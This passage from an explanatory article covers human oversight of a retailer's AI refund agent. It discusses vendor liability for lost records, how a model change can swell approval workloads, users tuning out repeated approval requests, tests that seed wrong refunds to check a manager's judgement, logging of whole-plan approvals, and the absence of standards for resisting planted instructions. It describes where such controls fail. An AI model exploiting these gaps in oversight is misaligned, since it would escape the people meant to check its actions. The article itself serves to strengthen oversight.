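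The retailer's own copy of the records also affects how much the vendor owes. If the vendor has automatic receipts showing that the weekend's entries arrived, and the retailer then lost them too, both companies have failed to keep the records, and the vendor would pay half the cap, or $300,000. If the entries never arrived, the retailer's daily count should have shown the gap by Sunday morning. A retailer that ignored it would have a weak claim to full payment for refunds it might have stopped that day.

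### Where the borrowed rules fit badly

Most of these rules assume that a system behaves the same way until somebody changes it, but AWS warns that an AI system can respond differently to the same prompt. The oversight vendor may also control none of the four parts that Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists as together shaping an agent's behaviour: the model, its instructions and guardrails, its tools, and the environment it runs in.

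Suppose the agent's builder switches to a new model, and refunds above $500 rise from 40 a day to 120. At two minutes each, the manager's reviews take four hours a day instead of 80 minutes. The threshold, the approver and the vendor's software haven't changed, and last month's tests would still pass. The retailer should tell the vendor about changes to the agent, just as the vendor gives notice of its updates. The retailer could also try the new model in what Morgan Lewis calls "shadow mode", where the agent proposes refunds but doesn't issue them.

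Approval also depends on judgement, which an assessor can't certify by inspecting software. An attestation can confirm that requests reach the right manager and that unanswered requests are blocked, but not that the manager thought about the answer. Anthropic has found that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. Sharma, a compliance specialist, warns that automated checks of suppliers may "simulate oversight" if nobody has clear authority to stop or escalate a case.

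The retailer could measure the manager's judgement directly by mixing 20 plainly wrong refunds into a month's real requests and counting how many the manager refuses. If the manager approved 15, the retailer would know that its oversight was poor, whatever certificates the vendor held. Managers may dislike such tests, and the retailer should respond to the results first with better summaries or more staff. The test would also miss subtle mistakes, which probably matter most.

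Anthropic has tried to reduce approval requests by letting users of its coding agent approve a whole plan at once. One approval may then cover dozens of actions, so a log that records only "approved" would not show what the person agreed to. The matrix would require a copy of the plan and a link from each action to the relevant part.

The largest difference from card security is that agent oversight has no common standard. Anthropic says that no rigorous, standard way exists to compare how well agent systems resist planted instructions or reveal their uncertainty, and that nobody independently verifies companies' own tests. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix may be the nearest substitute. Version 1.1 comes with a questionnaire for suppliers, guidelines for auditors, and a mapping to the EU AI Act, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance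 into Assessment Framework* (2026). But the Alliance says that agents raise questions of responsibility beyond the matrix's current scope.

A good standard would also need somebody to enforce it. Banks and card companies can penalise a shop that ignores PCI DSS, but the groups that publish AI charts can't penalise the retailer or its vendor. For refunds, the retailer's bank could perhaps enforce the standard by refusing to connect any agent whose owner can't show a recent test of what happens when a request goes unanswered.
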